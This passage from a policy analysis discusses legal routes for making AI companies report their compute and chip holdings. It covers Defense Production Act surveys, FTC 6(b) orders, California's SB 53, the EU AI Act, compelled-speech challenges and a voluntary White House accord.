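The president could order another mandatory survey of AI companies under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information about industries that matter to national defense. Anyone who willfully refuses to answer faces a fine of up to $10,000, and individuals can also go to prison for up to a year. The fine is trivial for an AI company, but few executives would risk prison. The main weakness is that the survey might not last, because Congress has to renew the power periodically and a new president can cancel the order, as happened in January 2025.

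EIA's authority is more durable, but it covers energy, so questions about a data center's tenants and their owners would stretch it. OMB's approval of a form also lasts no more than three years, so a later administration could end Form EIA-872 by not requesting renewal.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a power better suited to questions about ownership and control. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to file "annual or special" reports about their business. In January 2024 it used this power to ask Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. The FTC could ask for the same data every year.

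The FTC has required regular reports before. In the 1970s it ordered several hundred large manufacturers to report annual sales and profits for each line of business. Companies fought the program in court and lost in 1978. The FTC had the legal power to continue, but it never collected figures for any year after 1977.

An agency could use one of these powers for a first collection while Congress considered a law. Legislators would then learn which questions companies could answer, and officials could start using the data. The cryptocurrency survey suggests that the agency should go through the full comment process even if that adds several months.

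### What AI companies already have to file

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers generally have 15 days to report a serious safety incident. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

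The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of training a model above that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also record the computing resources and energy used in training and give the record to the Commission on request. The Commission can fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act also requires public authorities to register their use of certain high-risk AI systems in a database, which should eventually provide some data on deployment in government.

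| Law | What it reveals about compute | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | which developers have trained a model above 10^26 operations | chips owned or rented, division between training and serving |
| EU AI Act | which models exceed 10^25 operations, and the resources used to train them | chips owned or rented, total compute used to serve customers |

Both laws focus on dangerous models, as the Commerce Department's proposal did. A cloud company that only rented out its accelerators could own a million of them and file nothing under either law. SB 53's regular summaries come closest to a quarterly return, but companies write them in their own words, so nobody can combine them into industry totals.

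### Compelled speech

Companies can also challenge a disclosure law under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and others are using this argument against two California climate laws. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to disclose their emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. The challengers say both laws force companies to speak about controversial policy, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted* (2025).

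In November 2025 the federal appeals court for the western states blocked SB 261 while it considered the case, but left SB 253 in force. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025) notes that the court gave no reasons, so the order doesn't show that the judges thought numbers were easier to justify than narrative. But at a hearing in January 2026 they asked where to draw the line between standard factual data and reports that require judgment, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*. The court had not ruled by July.

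If the court draws the line there, a requirement to report a count of accelerators should be fairly safe from legal challenge. A confidential return would probably be safer still, because the company wouldn't have to say anything to the public. The requirement in SB 53 that a company describe its catastrophic risks would be easier to challenge, since the description involves much more opinion.

### The White House accord

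AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

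None of these steps requires a company to report how many chips it holds or how widely people use its models. But with access to a company's logs, the auditors could check how it divides its compute, which a supervisor without examiners would struggle to do. The six companies could add this to the auditors' work without waiting for Congress.

They could also stop whenever they liked, since the accord is voluntary. Amazon and Microsoft, which own and rent out large numbers of AI chips, aren't among the six, so even complete figures from all six would leave a large gap in the national total.

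Companies may adopt voluntary measures partly to avoid a law, as the oil industry's experience suggests. In 2017 a BP executive wrote in an email that the hope for a new voluntary methane program was "to stave off future regulation," according to the National Security Archive. The executive also expected regulation eventually to require the voluntary steps and not much more. If the accord's standards become the starting point for an AI law, a count of compute that the companies have already agreed to will be easier to get into that law.
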